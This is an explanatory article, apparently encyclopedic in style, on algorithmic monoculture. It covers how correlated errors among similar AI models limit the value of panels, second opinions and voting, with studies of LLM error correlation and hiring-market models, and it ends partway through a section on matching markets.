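# Homogenisation of judgement when many AI systems make similar decisions at high speed

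## What does it mean for many AI systems to share one judgement?

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on closely similar ones. In a polyculture, they use different algorithms or their own separate judgement. Researchers in computer science, economics and philosophy study monoculture because it changes how mistakes are distributed. If a hundred doctors or banks all consult one system, a flaw in it can affect every one of them on the same day, whereas they would make different mistakes at different times if each judged separately.

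OpenEvidence, an AI tool that searches the medical literature and answers clinicians' questions, is a current example from American medicine. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners used it over two and a half years, and the number of monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the company began to let any US hospital build the tool into its electronic records free of charge. The study measured use, not accuracy, and three of its authors work for the company, as *OpenEvidence* (2026), an article on a French-language site about medical AI, points out. The article adds that between 35% and 88% of the questions, depending on the specialty,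 were outside the asking doctor's own field, where a bad answer is hardest to spot.

Hundreds of US hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model, an older tool that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers who checked it against records from Michigan Medicine, a university health system, found that it had missed 1,709 of 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis, or 67%. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) notes that they defined sepsis differently from the developer, which may partly explain the gap between their results and the developer's. Later tests gave slightly better results. TechTarget, a trade publication, describes a review of outside tests of Epic's tools that scored the sepsis model at 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Because so many hospitals used the model, a doctor who checked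 with a neighbouring hospital might have received the same model's judgement again.

People who worry about such cases tend to combine three claims. The first is that similar systems make similar decisions, and therefore similar errors. The second is that this similarity can make a whole group less reliable, even if the shared system is better than the judgement it replaced. The third is that automated decisions come too fast for anyone to notice an error and undo it. Any of these can be true without the others, and each depends on different evidence. Much of that evidence comes from finance, where regulators have considered all three. Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks already use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). But only 5% of asset managers in a survey that year had given AI even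 partial authority over investment recommendations or trades.

The word monoculture comes from farming, where it means planting a single crop. A pest that kills one plant can then kill the whole field. Computer security specialists borrowed the word for networks of machines that all run the same software and so share the same security holes. A shared component can also fail on many machines at once without an attacker, and without any judgement being involved. *AI and systemic risk* (2025), from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), recounts how a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike brought down millions of Windows machines in 2024, and people had to repair each one by hand.

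Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan defined "algorithmic monoculture" in 2021 as many decision-makers using the same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) widened the definition to include systems that are built in similar ways, for instance by training on the same data. The wider definition fits current conditions better, since thousands of companies use AI models that trace back to a handful of providers.

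The farming comparison is weaker than it seems, and Raghavan himself, writing with the philosopher Brian Hedden, warns against relying on it in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026). A blight that destroys every potato leaves everyone without food. But if ten firms with one post each rank applicants by the same program, the first firm hires the top candidate, the next hires the runner-up, and so on until all ten posts are filled. Hedden and Raghavan observe that the same number of people go without a job as under ten different programs. They conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose, though they grant that a variety of algorithms can gather more information than a single one of the same quality. The farming comparison also leaves out the possibility that the judgement all the systems share is correct.

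### Why decisions match

Suppose ten banks refuse the same borrower. They may have bought the same credit model, or ten models trained on the same records. They may have used different models but relied on the same incorrect credit file. Nine may have refused because they saw the tenth refuse. Or the borrower may be unable to repay, and all ten banks recognised this. An observer who sees only the refusals cannot tell which explanation is correct.

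The word monoculture suggests that AI systems judge alike because they share a model or training data. Error correlation measures how much two decision-makers are wrong on the same cases, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together). Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data reliably made systems fail the same people. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted it. Using a model from a second supplier may remove only part of the error correlation. In *SynthAVE* (2026), large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text, checked product data for online shops. Their errors correlated at 0.53 between models of the same family and at 0.34 between models of different families. Rewarding difference is not enough either. *When Shippers Become Algorithms*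 (2026) cites an experiment in which human players diverged when a game rewarded them for it, but LLMs stayed as similar as before.

Variety among models does not protect against a bad source that all of them read. On 7 April 2025 a false report spread that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs. According to Roberts (2025), in *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause*, it began with a tweet at around 10 a.m., and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares, rose by over 7% and then lost nearly all of the gain. That one sentence could mislead human traders and trading software of many designs alike. A second source, or a rule against trading on an untraceable claim, would have helped.

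The same morning also provides an example of copying. According to the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, the broadcaster CNBC showed the unconfirmed headline on screen while trying to explain the jump in prices, and the news agency Reuters then ran a story based on CNBC's headline. A reader who saw the tweet, the broadcast and the agency story had seen three reports of a single rumour. Economists use the word herding for copying others instead of acting on one's own information. Software can do something similar. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* also cites work in which groups of interacting LLMs settled on common conventions without anyone coordinating them. Copying can be prevented by having each judge commit to an answer before seeing anyone else's. This works even if all the judges are of the same make, provided their errors are not already the same.

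When all members of a group have found the correct answer, forcing them to differ would only make some of them wrong. But good and bad reasons for agreement are mixed together. Bommasani and colleagues point out that hiring managers at different companies often agreed long before algorithms arrived, partly because the companies needed the same skills and partly because the managers shared the same prejudices.

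Two very accurate systems must agree most of the time, because both are usually right, but they can still fail different people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier research showing that many tasks admit many equally accurate models that disagree about particular people. The rate of agreement is therefore a poor measure of the danger. Bommasani and colleagues instead take the rate at which every system fails the same person and divide it by the rate expected by chance, given how often each system fails. A ratio of 1 means that shared failures are as common as chance predicts. A higher ratio needs careful interpretation, because a few very hard cases can raise it even among systems that have nothing in common.

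All of this assumes that someone knows which answers were wrong. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that if nobody checks the answers, a shared failure among AI systems can look exactly like confirmation.

### How much a crowd of similar systems is worth

Imagine N systems that each estimate the value of the same house. Each estimate is off by some error, which averages zero over many houses and has variance s² (the average of the squared error). Let r be the error correlation between any two systems. When r is not negative, each system's error behaves like the sum of two parts: one that all the systems share, with variance r·s², and one of its own, with variance (1−r)·s². Averaging the N estimates makes the private parts largely cancel, which divides their variance by N. It leaves the common part untouched. Hence:

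variance of the average error = s²(r + (1−r)/N)

As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first doesn't change, so their sum never falls below r·s². If each system is typically off by £10,000, the average of 1,000 independent systems is typically off by about £320. That error rises to about £3,200 if r = 0.1, and about £7,100 if r = 0.5.

A group of M independent systems would have an average with variance s²/M. Setting the two variances equal and solving for M gives the effective number of independent decision-makers, that is, the number of fully independent ones whose average would be as reliable as that of the correlated group:

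effective number = N/(1 + (N−1)r)

For 1,000 systems at r = 0.1 this is 1,000/100.9, or about 10. At r = 0.5 it is 1,000/500.5, or about 2.

| Error correlation r | 10 systems | 100 systems | 1,000 systems | No limit on systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | no ceiling |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The last column is 1/r, a ceiling that *RoPoLL* (2026), a paper on panels of LLM judges, states as a general law. Clemen and Winkler (1985) had already shown, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and noted that the upper limits tend to be low. In the table's row for 0.01, the correlation is small enough that it would be easy to overlook between two systems, yet it removes nine tenths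 of the value of a thousand.

The formula assumes that every pair is equally correlated and that somebody averages the answers, as a panel does. Nobody averages the lending decisions of a thousand banks, but their combined loss is a thousand times their average loss, so the same floor limits how far their mistakes can offset one another.

Many decisions are simply right or wrong, and for these the contrast is starker. Suppose ten systems each fail on 5% of cases. If they are independent, all ten fail together with probability 0.05^10, or about once in ten trillion cases. If they are identical, all ten fail together on 5% of cases. Over 1,000 cases, either group gives about 500 wrong answers out of 10,000. Independent systems make their errors on different cases for the most part, so a majority vote is almost never wrong. Identical systems all make the same errors on about 50 cases, with no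 dissent. A patient who consults one system faces the same risk in either group, but a second opinion can catch the error only if the systems are independent.

Actual LLMs fall between these extremes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine LLMs from seven model families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and calculated that they amounted to 2.18 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The annotators were themselves divided on some of the items, so part of the overlap may be a shared opinion rather than a shared mistake.

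### Likeness and speed

This arithmetic leaves out correction time, which is the time from the first wrong decision until someone stops or reverses the process. For the false tariff report, it was roughly half an hour if one counts from the tweet to 10:33 a.m. According to PolitiFact's chronology, that is when a CNBC correspondent relayed the White House's statement that the story was "fake news".

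Speed determines how many decisions fit into the correction time, and likeness determines how far their errors point the same way. A system that decides once a minute makes 30 decisions in half an hour; one that decides a thousand times a second makes 1.8 million. Either speed or likeness can be high while the other is low. Doctors who all learned a mistaken treatment from one textbook are alike and slow, whereas fast trading programs with unrelated strategies make many mistakes that mostly cancel. The ESRB lists "model uniformity" and "speed" as separate features of AI that can add to systemic risk, and notes that flash crashes, very fast price falls that largely reverse within minutes or hours, have so far done limited harm. Speed and likeness may still compound each other. In a market, each decision changes the prices from which the next one starts, and *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier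 Systems* (2026) argues that similar AI agents (systems that carry out a sequence of actions with little or no human approval of each step) can therefore build error upon error in a way that one-off tests miss. Likeness may also lengthen the correction time, because disagreement is one of the main ways people notice that something is wrong. But sharing a system can also make correction easier. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that discrimination may be easier to find and remove in one shared algorithm than in several different ones, and a repair to a shared system can reach all of its users. How these effects balance depends a good deal on whether a person can step in, and Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, doubts that people can approve every action AI agents take. In *Agents of change* (2026), she raises the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for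 faulty AI models instead.

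## How alike are the decisions of current AI systems?

Error correlation is easy to write as a formula but hard to measure. Researchers usually estimate it by giving many LLMs the same exam and comparing their answers. The simplest comparison is raw agreement, the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, but it overstates how alike good models are.

Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 four-option questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated. On average, both will be right on 81 questions (0.9 × 0.9), exactly one will be right on 18, and both will be wrong on 1. They will therefore agree on at least 81 questions on average. If each model had 50% accuracy instead, and their errors were still unrelated, they would agree on only about 33.

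Researchers correct for this in two ways. Some look only at the questions that both models got wrong and count how often the two picked the same wrong option. With three wrong options, random picks would match a third of the time. Others subtract the agreement that accuracy alone predicts:

agreement beyond accuracy = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

This value is 0 for unrelated models and 1 for models that always agree. The table compares the unrelated pair with a related pair of the same accuracy. The related models are both right on 85 questions and both wrong on 5. They choose the same wrong option on 4 of those 5.

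| Measure | Unrelated pair | Related pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw agreement | 81.3% | 89% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 5% |
| Same answer when both are wrong | 33% | 80% |
| Agreement beyond accuracy | 0 | 0.41 |
| Error correlation | 0 | 0.44 |

Raw agreement differs by less than eight points between the two pairs, while the related pair has five times as many shared failures.

### Exams and résumés

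*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 LLMs to 14,042 questions from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford University, and those of 349 LLMs to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When two models on HELM were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. The rate was above chance for 97.5% of model pairs on HELM and for every pair on Hugging Face.

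Buying from different companies made only a modest difference to how often models agreed on their errors. On HELM, two models from the same company did so about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy had a much larger effect there. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement on errors was more than 13 points higher. On Hugging Face the effects were closer in size, at about 7 points for a shared company, 8 for a shared architecture and 5 for accuracy. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related, so a customer who wanted a second opinion could have bought both without knowing how similar they were.

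The same researchers also had 20 LLMs score 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description, and rated 450 of the pairings by hand. They treated the gap between a model's score and the human score as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors correlated at about 0.65. This probably overstates how much the models' mistakes overlap, because any mistake by the human rater counts as an error for both models.

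Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75 to the power of 20) would get no interviews. When each firm instead used one of the 20 LLMs, picked at random, around 20% got none. The researchers acknowledge that some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for any firm.

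Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a finer measure, which they call chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). An LLM gives every option a probability. If one model splits 51 to 49 between two options and another splits 49 to 51, their top choices differ but their judgements are nearly identical. CAPA therefore asks how often two models would match if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities:

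observed agreement = average over questions of the sum, over options, of p₁ × p₂

expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(K − 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the two models give to an option, a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option, and K is the number of options. The two results then go into the formula for agreement beyond accuracy. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes coincided.

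Similarity between AI systems matters when one is used to check another. In one study, nine LLM judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%. Kim and colleagues found the same bias and explain that it arises because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given that answer itself.

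Goel and colleagues also trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger model improved more when the two initially made different mistakes (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain, or −0.35 after allowing for the gap in accuracy). This is plausibly because a model learns more from one that knows different things. The researchers do not claim to have proved that similarity causes either effect. That would require a way to make a model less similar to others without making it worse, which nobody has yet.

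### How much likeness should one expect?

Gorecki and Hardt (2025) reach a less gloomy conclusion in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*. They tested 50 LLMs on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. They found real similarity between the models, but it was rare for every model to reject the same person. Rewording the prompt also changed a single model's predictions somewhat. They place current systems between the extremes of one shared judgement and arbitrary variation. Their results may differ from those of the simulated job market partly because every firm in that simulation advertised the same job and rejected three quarters of applicants.

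Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) make a more basic criticism in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They argue that "too much agreement" has no meaning without a baseline for how much agreement to expect, and that earlier studies set this baseline too low because they ignored how hard each question was. Garg also worked on the study that found the 60% figure, and Raghavan helped to define algorithmic monoculture.

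Two models can agree more often than their accuracy predicts just because some questions are harder than others. If an exam has 50 easy and 50 hard true-or-false questions, two models might each get every easy question right and 60% of the hard ones, with unrelated errors on the hard ones. Each scores 80%. A baseline that uses only those scores predicts that both will be wrong on 4 questions (0.2 × 0.2 × 100) and that they will agree on 68. In fact both are wrong on 8 (0.4 × 0.4 × 50), and they agree on 76. Agreement beyond accuracy is therefore (0.76 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.25, which looks like monoculture. A baseline that takes difficulty into account predicts 76, which leaves no excess agreement.

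Jo and colleagues did this on a large scale with item response theory, a method that exam designers use:

probability that model j answers question i correctly = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is higher for easier questions, aᵢ reflects how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. They fitted this to data from the same two leaderboards, subtracted the predictions from the actual results and correlated what was left. The correlations were much weaker than under the baselines of Kim and Goel, and some that had been strongly positive turned slightly negative.

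The method infers difficulty from the models' own results, so a question counts as hard if many models missed it, even if they missed it because they had all learned the same mistake. Jo and colleagues demonstrate this problem. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which presumably have a good deal in common, the excess agreement almost disappeared, and it returned as they added models from other companies. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They conclude that the Hugging Face models show some monoculture, because those models cluster by developer and model family rather than by subject. They reach no conclusion about HELM.

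Difficulty can be measured without using the models. Kohli, whose nine judges amounted to about two effective votes, measured it by how much 100 human annotators disagreed. On the main dataset, independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, while the actual panel reached 72%. Difficulty accounted for 7% of that shortfall when Kohli sorted the items into three levels, and for 13.5% with ten levels. Across three datasets, the number of effective votes was between 4.0 and 5.8 for people and between 2.2 and 2.5 for the LLMs. This is decent evidence that difficulty does not fully explain the shortfall, though a question that people find easy may still be hard for any system that learned from text.

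The right baseline depends on the question. A regulator estimating how many loans could go bad at once should count all joint failures, whatever their cause, because hard cases limit the benefit of averaging just as shared training does. A bank deciding whether to switch supplier needs to know how many joint failures there are beyond those explained by difficulty, since the new model will also fail on cases that are hard for every model.

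### Measurements from 2026

Many of the models in the two large comparisons are now old. Newer studies tend to be smaller, and their results vary with the task. In *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people on psychology experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to succeed and fail on the same experiments. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.12) between Claude and Gemini in how far their answers strayed on 62 tasks, while the average correlation within a cluster of eight other models was 0.90. A firm could not safely infer from either result how alike Claude and Gemini would be on its own work.

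In a test of 15 models on Colombian law, models that answered a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but a majority vote was correct on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

How often models fail together also depends on the format of the question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often all of 67 models failed on the same question. This almost never happened with multiple choice, but it did happen with open-ended mathematics and code. It also happened with a set of science questions when the models had to answer without options, but almost never when they were given options. At least one of 67 models is likely to guess right among four options, so multiple-choice exams may understate how often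 every system fails together in ordinary use, where there is no list of answers.

Mixing model families may do little to make errors more independent. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small LLMs made rough numerical estimates, and the errors of different models correlated at 0.59. At that correlation, 30 estimates are worth about 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families.

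Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, did find that families matter for correlation, but hardly for the number of shared mistakes. They gave 15 models the same true and false claims and read each model's verdict with a simple classifier trained on its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The reason lies in a formula for the rate at which two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ and error correlation r are wrong together:

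shared error rate = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

A buyer who accepts less accurate models for the sake of variety can end up with more shared mistakes. Two models that are each wrong 10% of the time, with a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, are both wrong in 4.2% of cases. Two that are each wrong 15% of the time, with a lower correlation of 0.26, are both wrong in 5.6%.

### When difference pays

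Some agreement on exams reflects knowledge of the right answers. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) used questions with no right answer. They asked 16 LLMs and 301 people in the United States to name any city, colour, flower and so on, across 12 topics. Some only had to give a valid answer, some were told they would earn a reward for matching an unseen partner, and some were told they would earn one for differing from the partner. The reward for people was a dollar, whereas the LLMs were only told that a reward was at stake.

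| How often two partners gave the same answer | No incentive | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one LLM | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different LLMs | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The figures from this experiment are milder than the summary in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* suggests. LLMs did diverge when told to, and two different models gave the same answer at a rate fairly close to that of people. Copies of the same model did so almost seven times as often as people, though the rate varied widely by model. Copies of Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer 93% of the time, and copies of DeepSeek-R1 only 11%.

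The LLMs seem to have understood the task. In their written reasoning, they often proposed choosing something obscure, but two copies that both look for an obscure city can easily land on the same one. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy lowered the collision rate by only about 2 points. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes an LLM's output more random, helped, but the models still matched more often than humans did. Ballestero and colleagues got better results by having each model list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random. Copies then matched 12% of the time and different models 3%. A plain instruction to be different is therefore a weak safeguard for firms that gain by acting differently from one another, and they would do better to combine different models with a deliberate random draw.

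### Why models converge

Overlapping training data is the most obvious possible cause of similar decisions, since developers draw on much of the same public text. The naming experiment gives this explanation some support. None of its 12 topics had a correct answer, yet two different LLMs matched 36% of the time on average without any incentive, compared with 14% for people. Work by Bommasani and colleagues on systems that share training data also lends it some support.

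Memorised text cannot be the whole explanation. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tested four Claude models and two Qwen models on questions from prediction markets. Their errors correlated at 0.42 for events before the end of their training data and at 0.62 for events after it. If the models erred together mainly because they had learned the same false statements, the correlation should fall for events that no training text described. The study suggests instead that models with no information about an event make the same cautious guess, based on how often such events usually happen. Some of the rise may come from the events themselves, because a surprising result makes every sensible forecaster wrong at once. Surprising results may also account for some of the 0.77 correlation between three LLM forecasters' errors in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), although that paper puts the usual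 correlation for human forecasters at only 0.1 to 0.3.

Another possible cause is the later stage of training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, found that LLMs produce less varied output than their training data. Kim and colleagues, summarising that work, add that the narrowing is worse in models trained on human feedback. Goel and colleagues likewise found a stronger link between accuracy and similarity among models trained to follow instructions. This explains why each model settles on a few answers, but does not by itself explain why different companies' models settle on the same ones, unless the people who rate the answers have similar tastes or work from similar guidelines.

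The most benign explanation is that models converge because they are all getting closer to the truth. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 exam questions on which all 37 of its LLMs had been marked wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer, and in six of those seven cases the models were right, because the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Seven questions out of 160 is a small share, however. Kim and colleagues raise the possibility that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others and that better models tend to choose those. If so, part of the extra similarity among accurate models would consist of shared near misses.

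Shared mistakes can become rarer even if models grow more alike as they grow more accurate. Suppose that two older models are each wrong on 20% of cases, with an error correlation of 0.3, and two newer ones are each wrong on 5%, with a correlation of 0.6. By the formula from Gorbett and colleagues, the older pair are both wrong on 8.8% of cases and the newer pair on only 3.1%. But when the first model is wrong, the second is right 56% of the time in the older pair and only 38% of the time in the newer pair. People who rely on disagreement between the models to alert them to errors would face far fewer errors with the newer pair but miss a larger share of them.

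## When does relying on the same algorithm make a group's decisions worse?

Much of the case against sharing one algorithm rests on a result about voting that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group chooses between two answers, one of them correct, by majority vote. If each member is right more than half the time and their errors are unrelated, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows and approaches certainty. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) describes results of this kind as the technical core of arguments that democracies tend to decide well.

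Five independent judges who are each right 70% of the time reach a correct majority when three, four or all five of them are right:

10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

If judges are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently, their majority vote is right about 78% of the time with three judges, 84% with five and 92% with eleven. A model that is right 80% of the time is better than any one of these judges, but a vote among copies of it is still right only 80% of the time, however many copies vote. Five or eleven judges are therefore more accurate than the copies, but three are not.

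The judges lose this advantage if their own errors correlate. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, works with a model in which all the judges listen to one source that is as accurate as they are. On each question, each judge copies the source with probability π and otherwise judges alone. The error correlation r between any two judges is then π². For judges who are each right 70% of the time, the majority does as follows:

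| Number of judges | Never copy (r = 0) | Copy a quarter of the time (r ≈ 0.06) | Copy half the time (r = 0.25) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 81% | 75% |
| 11 | 92% | 86% | 74% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 70% |

In the last column, a large group is worse than a small one. When the source is wrong, a judge who copies it half the time is right only 35% of the time, so a big enough group is almost sure to choose the wrong answer. In the middle column, a judge is still right 52.5% of the time when the source is wrong, so a very large group is almost sure to choose the right answer. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, the majority of an unlimited number of judges fails exactly as often as some shared cause pushes the judges' accuracy below 50%. A weaker shared influence only slows the improvement as the group grows. The ceiling of 1/r on the effective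 number of independent decision-makers still limits how precisely the share of correct votes settles, but the majority is right whenever that share is above half.

Panels of LLMs seem to gain little from voting. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), the majority of three LLM trading signals was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% that independent signals would have reached. Their errors correlated at 0.96, so the three were equivalent to only 1.03 independent signals. Kohli's panel of nine judges barely beat its best member on one dataset (72.0% against 71.8%) and did worse on two others (77.7% against 84.2%, and 88.7% against 91.2%). Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. A panel still offers some protection against picking a bad judge, since a buyer may not know in advance which one is best.

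Correlation also makes agreement less informative. When five independent judges who are each right 70% of the time all agree, they are right 98.6% of the time. If each judge instead copies a common source half the time, they all agree on 35% of questions rather than 17%, but are right in only 90% of those cases. Disagreement is normal even in a good panel. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) considers 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time. Users would see at least two advisers on each side for about 61% of questions, although the majority would almost never be wrong. A user who took those splits as a sign of failure and switched to a single adviser would lose accuracy.

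### Two firms and one pool of candidates

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can harm hiring firms, even though they do not usually vote on candidates.

In the model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it. Each firm chooses whether to have its own staff draw up a private ranking of the candidates or to use a somewhat more accurate algorithm. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, including the same mistakes. A firm chosen at random then hires the top candidate on its list, and the other firm hires the highest-ranked candidate still available on its own list.

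Take three candidates worth 2, 1 and 0, and suppose that rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a factor φ. Let φ be 2 for the private rankings and 2.2 for the shared one. A private ranking then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the shared one does so 60% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire depends on both firms' choices:

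| | Rival ranks privately | Rival uses the shared ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm ranks privately | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | 1.282 | 1.239 |

Each firm gets more from the shared ranking, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore choose it and get 1.239 each, although they would have got 1.241 if both had ranked privately. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow all traffic.

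When both firms use the shared ranking, the firm that hires first gains, since its hire is worth 1.478 on average instead of 1.429. But the firm that hires second loses slightly more, getting 1.000 instead of 1.054. When the shared ranking wrongly puts the middle candidate first, it places the best candidate above the worst only 69% of the time. A private ranking does so 76% of the time, despite being less accurate overall, because it is a fresh assessment of the best candidate.

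In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the loss from sharing an algorithm comes from ordinary ranking errors and occurs even when conditions stay the same. They point out that this might make the loss hard to notice. Critics of monoculture usually fear a shock instead, where the shared algorithm works well until conditions change and then fails everywhere.

Their theorem states that a trap of this kind exists, however accurate the private rankings are, if two conditions hold. The first condition is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top name on either list is on average better than the second name on the same list. A firm that hires second then prefers an independent ranking to a copy of its rival's. The second condition is that a firm does better when it hires after a less accurate rival, because that rival leaves better people behind.

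To see why these conditions produce a trap, suppose the shared ranking starts out exactly as accurate as the private ones and then improves. At first, a firm whose rival shares would rather rank privately, by the first condition. Once the shared ranking is nearly perfect, the firm would rather share. At some accuracy in between, the two choices are equally good for the firm. By the second condition, either one then gives it less than it would get if both firms ranked privately. So at that accuracy, and a little above it, both firms share and both are worse off than if they had ranked privately.

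In the numerical example, the trap exists only in a very narrow range, when the shared ranking puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the shared ranking does better ranking candidates independently. Above it, two firms do better if both use the shared ranking than if neither does. The loss from sharing is only about 0.2%. Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated a similarly small loss for three firms and four candidates, with 0.551 per firm with sharing and 0.552 without. With a different model of ranking errors, they found a loss of about 4%.

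The effect also depends on how errors in the rankings are distributed. It disappears under the Plackett–Luce model, which draws candidates one at a time, with better candidates more likely to be drawn. Once the first candidate is taken, the rest of a shared list is statistically as good as a new one, so each firm should use the most accurate ranking it can get. If errors follow a Laplace distribution, in which large errors are more common than under a bell curve, the theorem holds for three candidates but can fail for 15. A firm may then do better with its rival's ranking than with an independent one of equal accuracy. The Mallows model always produces the effect, but it uses only the candidates' order, not how far apart they are in quality, and Kleinberg and Raghavan advise some caution about it.

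In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show that firms pursuing their own interests lose at most half of the best possible total value, for any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private rankings. Of the candidates who would be hired under the best arrangement, either those worth at least half the total value get hired anyway, or those worth at least half are still available when the firms that would have hired them take their turns. In the second case, each of these firms could get someone as good by switching its ranking. Since it has not switched, it must already be doing at least as well.

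The guarantee requires that no candidate has negative value and that every ranking is more likely than not to put any two candidates in the right order, given where it places the others. Systematic bias can break the second requirement, and if the bias is bad enough, the loss has no limit. Even when the guarantee holds, it allows a loss of up to half, which is a lot, but the losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated are far smaller.

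### Many firms and a fixed number of places

The advantage of separate judgement can be much greater when there are many firms. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) models a market with fewer places than applicants, in which applicants differ about which firm they like best. Each firm sees an applicant's true value plus a random error, which is the same for every firm under monoculture and separate for each firm under polyculture. The market settles into a stable matching, where no firm and applicant would both prefer each other to what they have. In this model, all firms have the same cutoff score. Each firm makes an offer to everyone it scores above that cutoff, and applicants take the offer they like best.

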